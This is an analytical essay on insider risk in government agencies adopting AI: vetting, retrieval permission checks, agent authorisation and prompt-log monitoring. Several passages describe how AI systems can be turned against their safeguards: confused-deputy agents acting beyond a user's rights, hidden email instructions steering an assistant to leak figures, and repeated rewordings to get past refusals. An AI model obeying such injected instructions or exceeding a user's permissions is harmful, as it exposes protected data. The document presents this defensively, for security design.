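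Preparation is only part of the interval. People also hesitate, sometimes for years, and an AI model may not change how long that lasts. The value of a late alert also depends on the type of harm. A spy who passes documents for a decade can do most of the damage after the first alert, so a late alert is still valuable, but it is nearly worthless against a single act of sabotage or a bulk leak. The Akhter brothers began their attack immediately after they were dismissed, which left no time for a record check.

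### The critical path

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, which Shaw and Sellers published in the CIA's journal in 2015, sets out the best-known account of how a trusted employee comes to do harm. The critical path begins with predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules or poor social skills. Stress at work, at home or over money then aggravates these weaknesses. The person starts behaving in ways that worry others, perhaps by arguing with colleagues or violating security rules. Finally, the employer ignores the behaviour or handles it badly, which increases the risk.

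Very few people go through all of this, and even those who do may never cause harm. Shaw and Sellers argue that intervention can take someone off the path. They describe Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian later convicted of espionage, whose mother died suddenly and whose wife then learned she had cancer. He did most of his spying in the three years before she died. None of the seven record categories covers bereavement or a spouse's illness, but a supervisor would probably have known about both and could have offered leave or counselling.

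A clumsy response to an insider's misconduct can increase the risk or leave it in place. A chief information officer who was fired for spying on executives' messages hacked the company several years later and blamed the humiliating way security staff had treated him. After Chelsea Manning had a violent episode, the Army took away her weapon but left her access to classified files.

The evidence behind the critical path is weaker than its popularity suggests. Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which 92% of insiders had experienced at least one bad event at work before giving protected information to a foreign government. Without a comparison group, this figure means little, because many loyal employees have also had a poor performance review or a quarrel with a colleague. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues,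 2019) calls the path a descriptive framework rather than a predictive one, and concludes that it was premature to screen every Defense Department applicant for the predispositions the path names. The path is more useful for judging when help might work than for identifying future spies.

The last step before the act is preparation, which can include research, acquiring skills, recruiting others and rehearsing. In a study of attacks on financial companies' computer systems, the planning was noticeable in 37% of cases. Other people had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases. In about two thirds of those, or roughly one in five cases overall, the people who knew included co-workers.

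A model could reduce that share by replacing a human helper who might have talked. Preparation becomes shorter and more private, although it may leave a trace in the prompt log.

### Reports, help and network activity

Supervisors and colleagues are the most likely to notice a grievance in the week it forms, but it is often difficult to get them to report it. *Identifying At-Risk Employees* (2012) found that in many insider crimes, managers and co-workers had seen signs of stress or disgruntlement but nobody had raised an alarm. Much the same happened in Teixeira's unit. People may fear ruining a colleague's career, expect retaliation or believe that management favours the person concerned. Reporting is easier if it usually leads to a conversation and some help rather than a suspended clearance.

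Britain calls this stage of vetting aftercare, and it relies heavily on people who know the employee. Vetted staff must report changes such as a new partner or serious debts, and their managers are expected to raise concerns. People with Developed Vetting, the level for regular access to Top Secret material, also complete a security appraisal each year, to which their line manager contributes. Formal renewals continue at fixed intervals. A manager who sees someone every day may be able to raise a concern without waiting for the yearly form, which is no faster than an automated check.

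Employee assistance, such as counselling or debt advice, addresses the motive, so it would remain useful however capable the models became. It depends on people asking for help early. In 2021 a vetting official said in the War Department article that the agency preferred to hear about an incident from the employee before it received an alert, and that people who came forward would most likely receive assistance. It is hard to help employees this way if they believe that admitting to a debt will put them under surveillance.

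Linking vetting alerts to network activity is the most promising of the proposals, but its main problem is that the alerts and the network records may be held by different organisations. DCSA (2025) describes its vetting as complementing the insider threat work of the agency that granted the clearance. A large new debt is common, and so is a search outside someone's usual work, but the two together deserve a closer look. After a serious alert, an agency could review the person's recent network activity and suspend their ability to run AI agents until the inquiry ended. That would shorten the dangerous period, because the restriction could begin before anyone had established the facts.

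Doing this for all 45,000 new alerts a quarter would subject many harmless people to extra scrutiny. Limiting it to high-risk alerts would be more reasonable, though even the 2% that Homeland Security rates high-risk comes to about 10,000 a quarter.

A more intrusive proposal is to look for distress in what employees write. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* (2025) reproduces a paper by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an industry group, that recommends software to analyse the sentiment of messages on social media and other platforms. This might detect a recent grievance, but it would require the government to read a great deal about employees' private unhappiness. The paper acknowledges that this could harm privacy and morale.

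### AI in background checks

DCSA was still exploring AI for continuous vetting in April 2024, according to CDO Magazine's *DCSA to Harness AI for Federal Vetting Expansion* (2024). AIChief's *Pentagon uses AI to vet employees passing mom test* reports that David Cattler, then the agency's director, wanted systems that could explain their recommendations, and that the agency was using AI to rank existing threats rather than relying on models like ChatGPT.

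DiMolfetta reported that by June 2026 the agency was crediting AI with cutting background checks from "months to hours". That can apply only to parts of the process, because initial investigations in the same quarter still took an average of 57 days for moderate-risk posts and 82 days for high-risk ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

A separate system called eVetting applies fixed rules to simple cases. In 2025 it made more than 102,000 favourable decisions across 34 agencies and saved an estimated 4.2 million days, or about 41 days per case. Its main weakness is that someone with a clean file may still be untrustworthy.

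DCSA's newer AI tools pass their small decisions to a human, but even a low error rate per decision can leave mistakes in many files. In a hypothetical case where each file required 20 such decisions and the software got each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of files would contain at least one mistake. A reviewer who sees only a summary may miss the mistake, which could delay an honest person's job or hide a detail that should have prompted an interview.

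Faster review would still help, because it shortens the part of the delay that the government controls. It would also free investigators to talk to people, which matters more as written answers become easier to polish. The experts Baweja and colleagues interviewed already expected applicants to misrepresent themselves in psychological tests. Someone with something to hide can now ask a model to word their questionnaire answers so that nothing stands out.

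## Need-to-know when a model does the searching

Vetting will always miss some untrustworthy people, so access control limits what they can reach. Networks enforce those limits with clearance labels and permission lists. The difficulty of searching has also limited what people see, because many could open far more files than they knew how to find. A model that searches in response to plain-language questions removes much of that difficulty. Agencies can stop it from showing users documents they aren't allowed to read, but they have no reliable way to stop it from combining hundreds of permitted documents into something the user was never meant to know.

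### Labels, compartments and roles

The classic rules for computers that hold classified information come from a mathematical model that David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for the US Air Force in the 1970s. Every user and every document has a label, made up of a level such as Secret and a set of compartments. The first rule, often shortened to "no read up", allows a user to read a document only if both of these conditions hold:

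**user's level ≥ document's level**

**user's compartments include all the document's compartments**

Someone with a Top Secret clearance and access to a submarine compartment can therefore read a Secret submarine report, but not a Secret report from a North Korea compartment. The second rule, "no write down", stops a program working with Top Secret material from writing to a Secret file, where people with lower clearances could read it.

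Under these rules, an answer that a model bases on one Secret and one Top Secret document must have a Top Secret label and the compartments of both documents. The same applies to anything else the model writes while those documents are still in the conversation.

Labels are too coarse to enforce need-to-know, since two people with the same clearance and compartments may do different jobs. Bell and LaPadula's third rule therefore also requires the user to have permission for the particular file. Setting those permissions person by person is slow, so most organisations set them by role. *HONEYBEE* (2025), a paper on searching restricted documents, describes how administrators usually group users into roles such as HR, finance or engineering and give each role access to certain data.

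A more flexible method uses attributes. A rule might let analysts open a report only if its region matches their assignment and the assignment has not ended. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, find problems with both roles and attributes. A role is too broad to determine whether a particular request is proper, and attributes are only as reliable as the records behind them. If nobody updates an analyst's assignment record, the rule will keep granting access to the old region.

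### Permissions wider than anyone's job

Administrators tend to set permissions too broadly because employees complain at once when they cannot open a file but rarely report having too much access. Hanssen, Manning and Teixeira could all open far more files than their jobs required. Written rules limited access to those with a need-to-know, but the computer systems did not enforce them.

Giving most employees access to more files than they needed did little harm when they had to search for themselves. A clerk might have permission to open 500,000 files and need only 2,000, but the rest were in folders the clerk had never heard of, under code names that meant nothing to an outsider. With a model connected to the same files, the clerk can ask which suppliers have complained about a new radar and get an answer with the relevant passages attached.

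Companies have already run into this. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, cites a 2024 news item headlined "Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents, CEO Emails". Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, searches with the employee's own permissions, so a result like that usually means someone shared the files too widely long before the company started using Copilot.

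This evidence consists of individual cases and doesn't measure how common excessive permissions are on classified networks. An agency could check its own files fairly easily before connecting a model to them. It could log in as a few ordinary employees, search for salaries, passwords and other units' operations, and correct the permissions on whatever came back. If it skips this step, the model's permission filter will enforce the wrong permissions even if it works perfectly.

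### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval system builds an index. It splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. It then answers a question in five steps:

1. The user asks a question, and the system attaches the user's identity to it.
2. The system converts the question into numbers and searches the index for the closest passages.
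3. A permission filter removes the passages this user may not read.
4. The system passes the remaining passages to the model, together with the question.
5. The model writes an answer.

**The permission check must happen before step 4.** It is safest inside step 2, where it limits the search to what the user may read.

A separate filter at step 3, if it works, keeps forbidden text away from the model, but the user can miss good results. Suppose the search returns the 20 closest passages and the filter removes 17. The model gets only three, even though another 40 permitted passages may have ranked just below the cut-off. The user may also infer from a suspiciously thin answer that restricted files on the subject exist.

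Filters at step 3 also have bugs. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated 1,000 queries with the kind of errors that occur in real filters, and 0.2% of the queries leaked another group's data. When the database enforced the permissions, no queries leaked data. The bugs were built into the simulation, so 0.2% is not an estimate for any real network. But if two million users asked one question each, a 0.2% rate would mean 4,000 leaks.

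A check after step 5 is much worse, because the model has already read the forbidden passages and may have paraphrased them. Software that scans answers for secrets can catch a code word or an identity number, but will have difficulty recognising a restricted fact in new wording.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) provides the best test of early permission checks. It studied an assistant that remembers conversations with different groups of people. Liu labelled each remembered fact with the people who had been present, and let the assistant use a fact only if everyone in the current conversation had permission to know it. Across 10,000 artificial conversation histories, none of the 200,000 sets of material retrieved for the model contained a forbidden fact. A search that ignored permissions exposed forbidden facts in 82% of its sets.

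Early checking also raised the share of relevant, permitted facts among the top five results by 30 percentage points over the unrestricted search, where facts about other people took some of the places. Liu planted many such distracting facts, so the gain on an ordinary network would probably be smaller. The guarantee depends on correct labels and identities. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, warns that database checks work this reliably only when the permissions are tied to accurate records.

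Questions to a database of personnel or equipment need an even earlier permission check. If a user asks about "the Falcon contract" and the system asks which of three the user means, it may have revealed that two secret ones exist. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore recommends applying permissions before the system displays the choices, and keeping the check outside the language model.

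Permissions also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, warns against checking permissions only when a system starts up. An employee who loses access to a file at nine in the morning should not keep getting answers from it until the index updates at midnight.

### The confused deputy

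Checking permissions at the right moment is useless if the system checks the software's permissions instead of the user's. The software needs permission to read all of an agency's files to index them, so if it answers questions using that same permission, every user can in effect read everything.

The programmer Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in 1988. His example was a compiler that had permission to write to a company's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the system did not record on whose behalf the compiler was acting.

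*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee without access to the HR database who asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, so it runs the query. An insider can exploit this without hacking skills or a stolen password.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a more damaging case. An organisation gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider from outside the IT team asks the agent to apply an update to every machine and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. According to the guidance, actions under a trusted agent's identity also produce records that look legitimate, so investigators may take longer to notice anything wrong.

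The remedy is to pass the user's identity with every request and check that user's permissions at the file or database. This gets harder when one agent hands work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe chains in which the last agent uses a credential that identifies the software but not the person who started the task. The database can then verify that the request comes from an approved program, but not who is behind it.

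### Models trained on mixed material

Retrieval keeps secrets in files, so a system can check a user's permissions for each document. Training builds the material into the model's internal numbers, and no part of the model corresponds neatly to one document. An administrator therefore cannot block the submarine reports for one user and allow them for another.

The Defense Department has reportedly considered such training. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, citing MIT Technology Review, says companies would train military versions of their models on classified data in a secure data centre, and the department would remain the sole owner of the data. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy efforts at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole department used one such model, staff could get information above their clearance. On the unclassified side, Fortune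 reported in September that the military version of ChatGPT does not use the department's data to train its models.

Models can repeat their training data word for word. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, on 500 documents from its training data that each contained a real identifier, such as an email address. Given the text before the identifier and repeated attempts, the model reproduced the exact identifier for 83 documents, or 16.6%. It did not do so when given text from a different document, so these were not just common strings it would have produced anyway. A prompt of about a dozen words was enough. The rate for a newer model trained on classified reports could be higher or lower, but even 1% would be too high if the reports named covert agents.

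Developers can train a model to refuse certain questions, but it sometimes answers them anyway. Suppose the model refuses 99.9% of the time and an insider tries 1,000 different wordings. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that the other common defences also lower the probability of a leak without ruling it out. Removing names from the training data leaves the plans and policies in it. Output filters cannot tell whether an answer came from a document that the user is not allowed to read. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model, offers a mathematical guarantee, but a secret may be spread over hundreds of related records. Protecting the whole group takes so much added noise that the model becomes much less useful.

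Their alternative is a strict rule that a person may use a trained model only if that person has permission to read every document used to train it. Choosing the documents is difficult because adding more can reduce the number of people allowed to use the model. Suppose an office has 50 people and 100 documents, of which everyone may read 40 and a logistics team of ten may also read another 30. The office could train a model on 40 documents for all 50 people, or on 70 documents for only the logistics team.

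Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the combination with the most person-document pairs. Here that would be the first model, with 2,000 pairs against 700, although the logistics team might find the second far more useful. An administrator can also name the intended users first, and the method then selects the documents they can all read. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, which companies use to train models on their own files, includes an early version of the method, so the idea is practical at least for ordinary businesses.

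The paper applies the same principle to retrieval when several people are involved. If Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, the assistant should use only documents that both may read, unless Alice explicitly agrees to share more. Otherwise, a hidden instruction in Bob's email could make the assistant encode a project's $7 million earnings in the draft by proposing a meeting on 7 May, and Alice might approve it without noticing.

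The rule is sound, but it would be expensive on a classified network. Ten compartments can form 1,024 different combinations, and need-to-know divides people even more finely. Permissions also change after training. When an employee leaves a compartment, the agency has to end that person's access to every model trained on the compartment's documents. When a document becomes more restricted, the agency may have to retrain any model trained on it. For most classified work, it makes more sense to train on material that all the users may read and keep the rest in files for retrieval.

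### Answers built from permitted documents

Even with perfect permissions, a model can reveal sensitive information that no single document contains by combining facts that are harmless separately. This is called aggregation, and American classification rules have long recognised the danger. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the standard for classification and that the separate items do not reveal.

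A surprise party works the same way. Priya, who works in accounts, asks the office model what is happening on Friday afternoon. It finds four documents that every employee may read:

- the room calendar, which shows the largest meeting room closed for "maintenance" from three to five;
- a kitchen order for a cake for 80 people, due on Friday;
- a staff list, which shows that Priya will complete 30 years with the company that day;
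- a visitor list with the names of two of Priya's former managers.

The model replies that Priya's colleagues are probably planning a surprise party for her. The permission filter worked correctly, since Priya was entitled to read all four documents. The rules for labelling the answer would not have helped either. Bell and LaPadula's rules give an answer the highest label among its sources, and Liu's system restricts a combined item to people who may see every source. Everyone in the office may see these sources, and the combination that reveals the secret has no label of its own, so both methods would let everyone see the answer.

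Reviewers could mark a few dangerous combinations in advance but not check all of them. An answer that draws on 300 documents involves 44,850 possible pairs and nearly 4.5 million groups of three. The work of collecting and comparing so many documents used to give some protection, and most of the people who did it well were experienced analysts.

Models can also guess at redacted text within a document. Klein (2024) argues in *AI and Declassification* that foreign governments could use them this way on declassified American papers. The surrounding sentences provide context, the size of each black box suggests the length of the missing text, and a model can work through far more documents than a team of analysts could. Many of the guesses would be wrong, but an expert could discard those and follow up the few that looked promising. An insider could do the same with partly redacted reports,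 and would usually have more context to work from.

Nobody has a satisfactory way to limit aggregation. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent permissions and listed this among the main unsolved problems. The proposals include tracking which sources contributed to an answer, limiting how much a person can retrieve, and asking a human to approve especially sensitive summaries. A daily limit of 200 documents would slow a clerk assembling a picture of submarine movements, but a patient clerk could spread the work over a month and keep notes. A prompt log might reveal the pattern later.

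### The overlap rule for agents

An agent can change and send things as well as read them, so its permissions matter even more than a chatbot's. It should be able to take an action only if the user may take it, the agent's own limits allow it, and the task requires it.

**agent's rights = user's rights ∩ agent's limits ∩ task's purpose**

The symbol ∩ means that an action must belong to every set. In the following example, a logistics officer asks an agent to find out why deliveries to a base were late last month.

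| Action | Officer may do it | Agent's limits allow it | Task requires it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read delivery records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read another unit's repair logs | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Read supplier contracts | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Change the delivery schedule | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The repair logs are an example of the confused deputy problem, because the agent could open them but the officer could not. The officer can still read the supplier contracts in person, which is slower but keeps a large set of prices away from an automated tool. The ban on changing the schedule mainly prevents accidents, since the agent can look for the cause of a delay without trying to fix it.

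Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a working demonstration of the first two parts. Bob, a user, has access to finance and administration files, and one agent has access to finance and engineering files, so when the agent acts for Bob it can open only finance files and public ones. Even an agent with access to every department cannot show Bob an HR file. The system refuses any agent request that isn't made on behalf of a user, and it records each hand-off from one agent to the next.

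The task is the hardest part of need-to-know to enforce. *ATH Protocol* describes a scheme in which the agent requests the permissions it needs for each task. This helps when the agent states its task accurately and requests no more than it needs, but an insider can give it a false purpose. *DelegateGuard* (2026) instead uses a trusted component to turn the user's authorisation into a fixed grant, which covers the purpose, the permitted operations and the places where the agent may send data. An agent that delegates part of the job can narrow the grant but never widen it. Somebody still has to define the purposes sensibly, because one as broad as "support operations" would exclude almost nothing.

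The checks also have to run outside the model. A model told to stay within its task will usually comply, but Surapani and colleagues argue that only a separate control can block a forbidden action every time. A control close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one at the database, which may receive only a credential. If an agent finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, as in the invented case of the office manager, the database will treat the agent as the administrator. The overlap rule therefore works only if agents cannot obtain other people's credentials.

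The rule stops an agent from adding to an insider's rights, but the insider can still misuse existing rights. It would therefore have done little about Manning, who had permission to read the cables. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners went further and advised organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The NSA, part of the Defense Department, was one of those partners. The guidance came out in May 2026, the same month the department announced its eight agreements to put AI on classified networks.

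### What tight limits cost

Limits on sharing can also do serious harm. By March 2000 the CIA had learned that one future September 11 hijacker had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not have them put on a watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending followers to American flight schools. In August, the FBI agents in Minneapolis who investigated Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flight student, had not seen the warning.

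The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that agencies had compartmentalized information too much, and it called for incentives for sharing to balance the need-to-know rule. Agencies then shared more widely, which was part of the reason Manning could later reach so many diplomatic cables.

A model with access to both the Phoenix warning and the Minneapolis file might well have put them side by side. That would also have been aggregation, which governments employ intelligence analysts to do. Secrecy rules were only part of the problem. Both offices belonged to the FBI, and a better search tool might have helped without changing who could read what.

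Former CIA analysts now describe the same dilemma with AI. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, who runs a company that prepares documents for such systems, says that if every analyst's assistant had all of an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window". Emily Harding, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the choice "kind of a Catch-22", because a model with too little information can't do its job. Each team could have its own restricted library, so that an Iraq analyst's assistant has no Chinese documents to find. That would protect the Chinese documents well, but the assistant would miss a Chinese report about weapons on their way to Iraq.

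These drawbacks come from narrow permissions, and checking permissions earlier makes them only slightly worse. Liu found that checking before the search lost no permitted results compared with a system enforcing the same policy. An agency can therefore fix late filters and confused deputies without making its analysts' work much harder. Narrowing overly broad permissions is riskier, because files that look irrelevant to a person's job occasionally turn out to matter.

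A partial compromise is to let analysts find out that a document exists without letting them read it. A 2009 American intelligence directive already lets analysts discover that information exists and then request it. A model could similarly tell the Iraq analyst that another office holds a relevant report and whom to ask for it. For the most sensitive sources, where even the existence of a report is secret, the model could alert the report's owner instead of the analyst. Someone has to handle requests quickly, or analysts will stop making them.

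## Recording what users ask a model

Agencies also monitor what people do on their networks to catch the misuse that access controls allow. Prompt logs contain what users want in their own words, which most computer records don't, so they are good evidence about someone already under suspicion. They are less useful for identifying new suspects, because honest and dishonest people ask many of the same questions, and judging everyone's questions has serious drawbacks.

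### What monitoring must record

The technical rules for user activity monitoring on classified networks come from a 2014 directive by the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. The directive requires agencies to be able to record what a person does "at any time, on any device accessing U.S. Government information". A technical bulletin from the National Insider Threat Task Force, or NITTF, lists five things an agency's system must be able to do:

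- record keystrokes;
- capture the full content of applications, including email and chat;
- capture images of the screen;
- keep track of a document after someone renames or moves it;
- tie everything it collects to a specific user.

This goes well beyond an ordinary audit log, which federal rules also require on unclassified systems. An audit log records events such as logons, deleted files, print jobs and downloads to a removable drive. It usually leaves out what the person typed or read.

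Nobody watches all this material as it comes in, so analysts write triggers, which are rules that produce an alert when someone does something unusual, such as printing far more than normal. An analyst checks the alert against the person's other records and may open a preliminary inquiry. If there are signs that classified information has reached a foreign power, the law requires the agency to tell the FBI immediately.

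The National Insider Threat Task Force recommends several checks on the analysts. Agency lawyers review the triggers, and the analysts sign nondisclosure agreements. Some programmes keep monitoring data on a separate network and have supervisors, colleagues or outsiders review what the analysts look at.

The task force also advises programmes to hide the detailed monitoring plan from the agency's IT staff, because so many of them are privileged users, with powers that ordinary users lack. This is harder with prompt logs, because the people who run an AI platform normally hold them. An analyst who asks them for one employee's prompts reveals whom the programme suspects, possibly to that employee. Automatically copying every prompt to the insider threat office would avoid this problem, but would also give the office a great deal of private material about people who have done nothing wrong.

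### What a prompt log adds

Suppose an audit log shows that an engineer opened 40 supplier reports in an hour and printed six. The engineer might have been preparing for a meeting or collecting material to sell. A prompt log might show that the engineer asked the model which reports revealed weaknesses in a radar, then asked for a summary without the suppliers' names. Those requests could still have an innocent explanation, but an investigator would have something specific to ask about.

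A prompt log can also show what a user learned. When a model answers from retrieved documents, the user may never open the files, and the audit log may list the software as the reader. A useful prompt log therefore has to include the user's identity, the question, the documents retrieved, the answer and every action an agent took.

On a classified network, a system that met the 2014 directive would already capture the question the user typed and the answer on the screen. A prompt log there mainly adds the retrieved documents and whatever an agent did after the user left. It adds much more on unclassified networks, where the national standards do not require agencies to monitor activity.

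The timing of a short question can make it very informative. About a minute after deleting a database, for example, Muneeb Akhter asked how to clear system logs. But someone who knows their questions are recorded can lie to the model about the purpose of a task or divide the task into harmless-looking pieces. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious software that already splits its requests to models in this way.

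### What current platforms keep

The Defense Department has published little about the logs of its main AI platform, GenAI.mil. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) confirms that the platform keeps users' chat histories. The department says that users need a common access card, so it can connect each conversation to a named person. No public document gives a retention period or explains whether insider threat staff can search the conversations. The office responsible for the platform did not answer detailed questions from DefenseScoop when the platform launched.

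Other government systems have published somewhat more:

| System | What it records | How long it keeps the record | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Chat histories; the rest is not public | Not public | Not public |
| NIPRGPT, a retired Air Force chatbot | All interactions | Not public | Users consented to misconduct, law enforcement and counterintelligence monitoring |
| USAi, a shared platform for civilian agencies | Prompts, answers, uploaded documents, searches and ratings | A limited period, then automatic deletion | Each agency's administrator |
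| Models on classified networks | Monitoring rules require the ability to capture chats | Not public | Insider threat analysts, under the general rules |

The NIPRGPT entry comes from the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025). NIPRGPT's consent notice exempted privileged communications with lawyers, psychotherapists and clergy from investigators' searches. The exemption probably did not cover employees who asked the chatbot itself for legal or emotional advice.

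GSA, the government's purchasing and property agency, runs USAi and leaves each agency to manage its own users' data. FHFA, the federal housing finance regulator, lists what the platform collects, including location data and internet addresses.

Insider threat staff can probably get prompt logs from unclassified platforms. The 2012 standards, reprinted by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, entitle them to relevant audit data from both unclassified and classified networks, and the task force lists application logs among the events an agency should audit. Staff can therefore ask for records, but the department has not disclosed whether it has set up a routine feed from GenAI.mil.

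Records law only partly settles the retention of prompts and outputs. The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) tells the owners of AI systems to retain all prompts and outputs as official records but also to determine which ones qualify, and it sets no retention period. The public can request the qualifying records under the Freedom of Information Act, so a soldier's question to a chatbot could become public. Under National Archives guidance, an agency has not necessarily "received" material that merely sits on a company's platform, so it may have no duty to preserve a full commercial log.

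DTEX, which sells monitoring software, refers to a minimum retention period of five years for classified monitoring data. Five years of records would cover less than a third of the 17 years Ana Montes spent spying for Cuba.

Reading every prompt is impractical. GenAI.mil had processed more than 57 million prompts by late May, according to CDO Magazine (2026), or nearly 350,000 a day since its launch. At 30 seconds per prompt, keeping up would take about 360 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Software would have to select prompts for review, and it would need some way to tell bad requests from good ones.

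### Four requests with several explanations

Wording alone is often a poor guide. An administrator, a counterintelligence analyst and a saboteur could each have a reason to make any of these invented requests:

| Request | Administrator | Counterintelligence analyst | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which accounts can delete the personnel database's backups?" | Removing permissions that nobody needs | Listing who could have caused a suspicious deletion | Choosing whose password to steal |
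| "How long do we keep records of file deletions?" | Planning storage | Checking whether evidence in an old case survives | Working out when it will be safe to act |
| "Write a script that locks an account and ends its open sessions." | Preparing for an employee's departure | Containing a suspect | Locking out colleagues who might intervene |
| "How did investigators catch past insiders?" | Writing a training course | Comparing a new case with old ones | Avoiding other people's mistakes |

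A reviewer can learn more from the person's role, their task, the time of the request and what they did next than from the wording of the request. Suppose a database administrator asks the model about backups on a Tuesday morning, has an open work order to tidy up permissions, and removes six permissions by lunchtime. An analyst has little reason to worry. If the same administrator asks late at night, two days after resigning and with no work order, and then logs in with one of the accounts the model listed, the analyst should act at once.

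Most real cases will fall between these two. A user's role is an especially unreliable guide because the people with the best excuse for asking about backups are also best placed to destroy them. Work orders are more useful, but a counterintelligence analyst on a secret inquiry may not have one that a reviewer is allowed to see. Administrators also often do maintenance at night to avoid interrupting other people's work.

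A user's actions after asking a question are usually the best evidence of why they asked it, but that evidence arrives late. The delay matters more with a saboteur who deletes a database five minutes after asking how than with a thief who collects documents for months. For sabotage, controls on the delete command are safer than relying on someone to interpret the question in time.

Prompts are most useful when an analyst already has a reason to look and reads them alongside other records. They can also clear people of suspicion. If an employee who downloaded 3,000 files had asked the model that morning how to move an office's archive to a new server, finding that request could end an inquiry before anyone interviews the employee.

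### Unapproved AI and the June 2026 bulletin

A prompt log covers only the system that keeps it, so it misses documents that an employee puts into a public chatbot the government has not approved. Raz and colleagues cite reports that senior officials had uploaded marked government documents to public versions of ChatGPT. Employees can also put forbidden material into an approved chatbot. The Treasury Department (2026) lists users entering restricted information among the privacy risks of its own ChatGPT service. The same can happen on GenAI.mil, where the Marine Corps forbids its staff to enter personal or health information.

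In June 2026, the Defense Department's Behavioral Threat Analysis Center, which advises the department's insider threat programmes, published a bulletin on unapproved AI use. It recommends adjusting monitoring to account for AI-related behaviour, and focuses on careless employees rather than people who deliberately use AI to do harm. A programme following that advice might, for example, add a trigger for large uploads to public chatbots. This would catch a clerk who pastes in a supply report to save time, but not someone who uses an approved model, within their permissions, to find the most damaging documents on the network.

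The bulletin supports its case with survey figures from DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), a press release about a study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. Of the organisations surveyed, 92% said generative AI had changed how employees access and share information, but only 13% had formally built AI into their business strategies and only 18% had fully included AI governance in their insider risk programmes. Negligence cost the average organisation $10.3 million a year, up 17%.

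DTEX has a commercial interest in these findings because it markets its software as meeting the monitoring requirements for classified networks. The institute carried out the study independently, but it surveyed only 354 organisations, all of which had suffered a serious insider incident. The fieldwork ended in September 2025, before GenAI.mil existed.

The $10.3 million is the cost of all negligent incidents, at an average of 13.8 a year and about $747,000 each. It is easy to misread as the cost of AI incidents alone because the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026) presents it under a heading about the cost of "shadow AI", a common term for unapproved AI tools. The published summary does not separate the incidents that involved AI.

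The survey gives only modest support for concentrating on carelessness. Negligence accounted for about 54% of incidents and 53% of costs. The rest involved malicious insiders or employees who were outwitted, for instance by someone who stole their passwords. These are averages for companies, and an intelligence agency could lose far more to one spy than to a hundred careless employees. Still, carelessness is common and fairly cheap to reduce, so the bulletin's advice is sensible but limited. Civilian guidance is also changing. In *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice*, Mascellino (2026) reported in September that the government's cybersecurity agency had added advice on AI to its insider threat guide.

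Raz and colleagues propose putting invisible identifiers in sensitive documents so that an AI company's filter could recognise and block the documents without assessing their content. This could work well for accidental uploads if AI companies agreed to install the filter.

### Driving people away from approved tools

If employees believe that somebody will judge everything they ask the model, some may ask fewer questions or ask them on their own phones. The agency would then lose the benefit of the tool and a record of those questions. The result could be worse on a classified network, because an employee who wanted outside help would have to carry the problem out of the building in memory or in notes.

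Research on the general public suggests that surveillance can change what people look up. The legal scholar Jon Penney found in 2016 that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by about a fifth after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013. Those readers had far less reason than a cleared employee to expect consequences.

Use of GenAI.mil has grown even though anyone who logs on to a military network sees a notice that the government monitors it. This growth is weak evidence that monitoring doesn't deter questions, because people have clicked through such notices for years and most of them use the platform for routine paperwork. A few well-publicised punishments over chatbot questions could deter users much more than the notice does. The department could survey staff about which questions they avoid, though the survey would have to be anonymous to get honest answers.

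### Whistleblowers

Someone who suspects wrongdoing often has to do research before reporting it. An employee might ask a model whether a contract looks fraudulent, what the law requires, and which inspector general handles complaints. A reviewer reading the log could think the employee was disgruntled and collecting material for a leak. The log would also identify the employee before they had decided whether to come forward.

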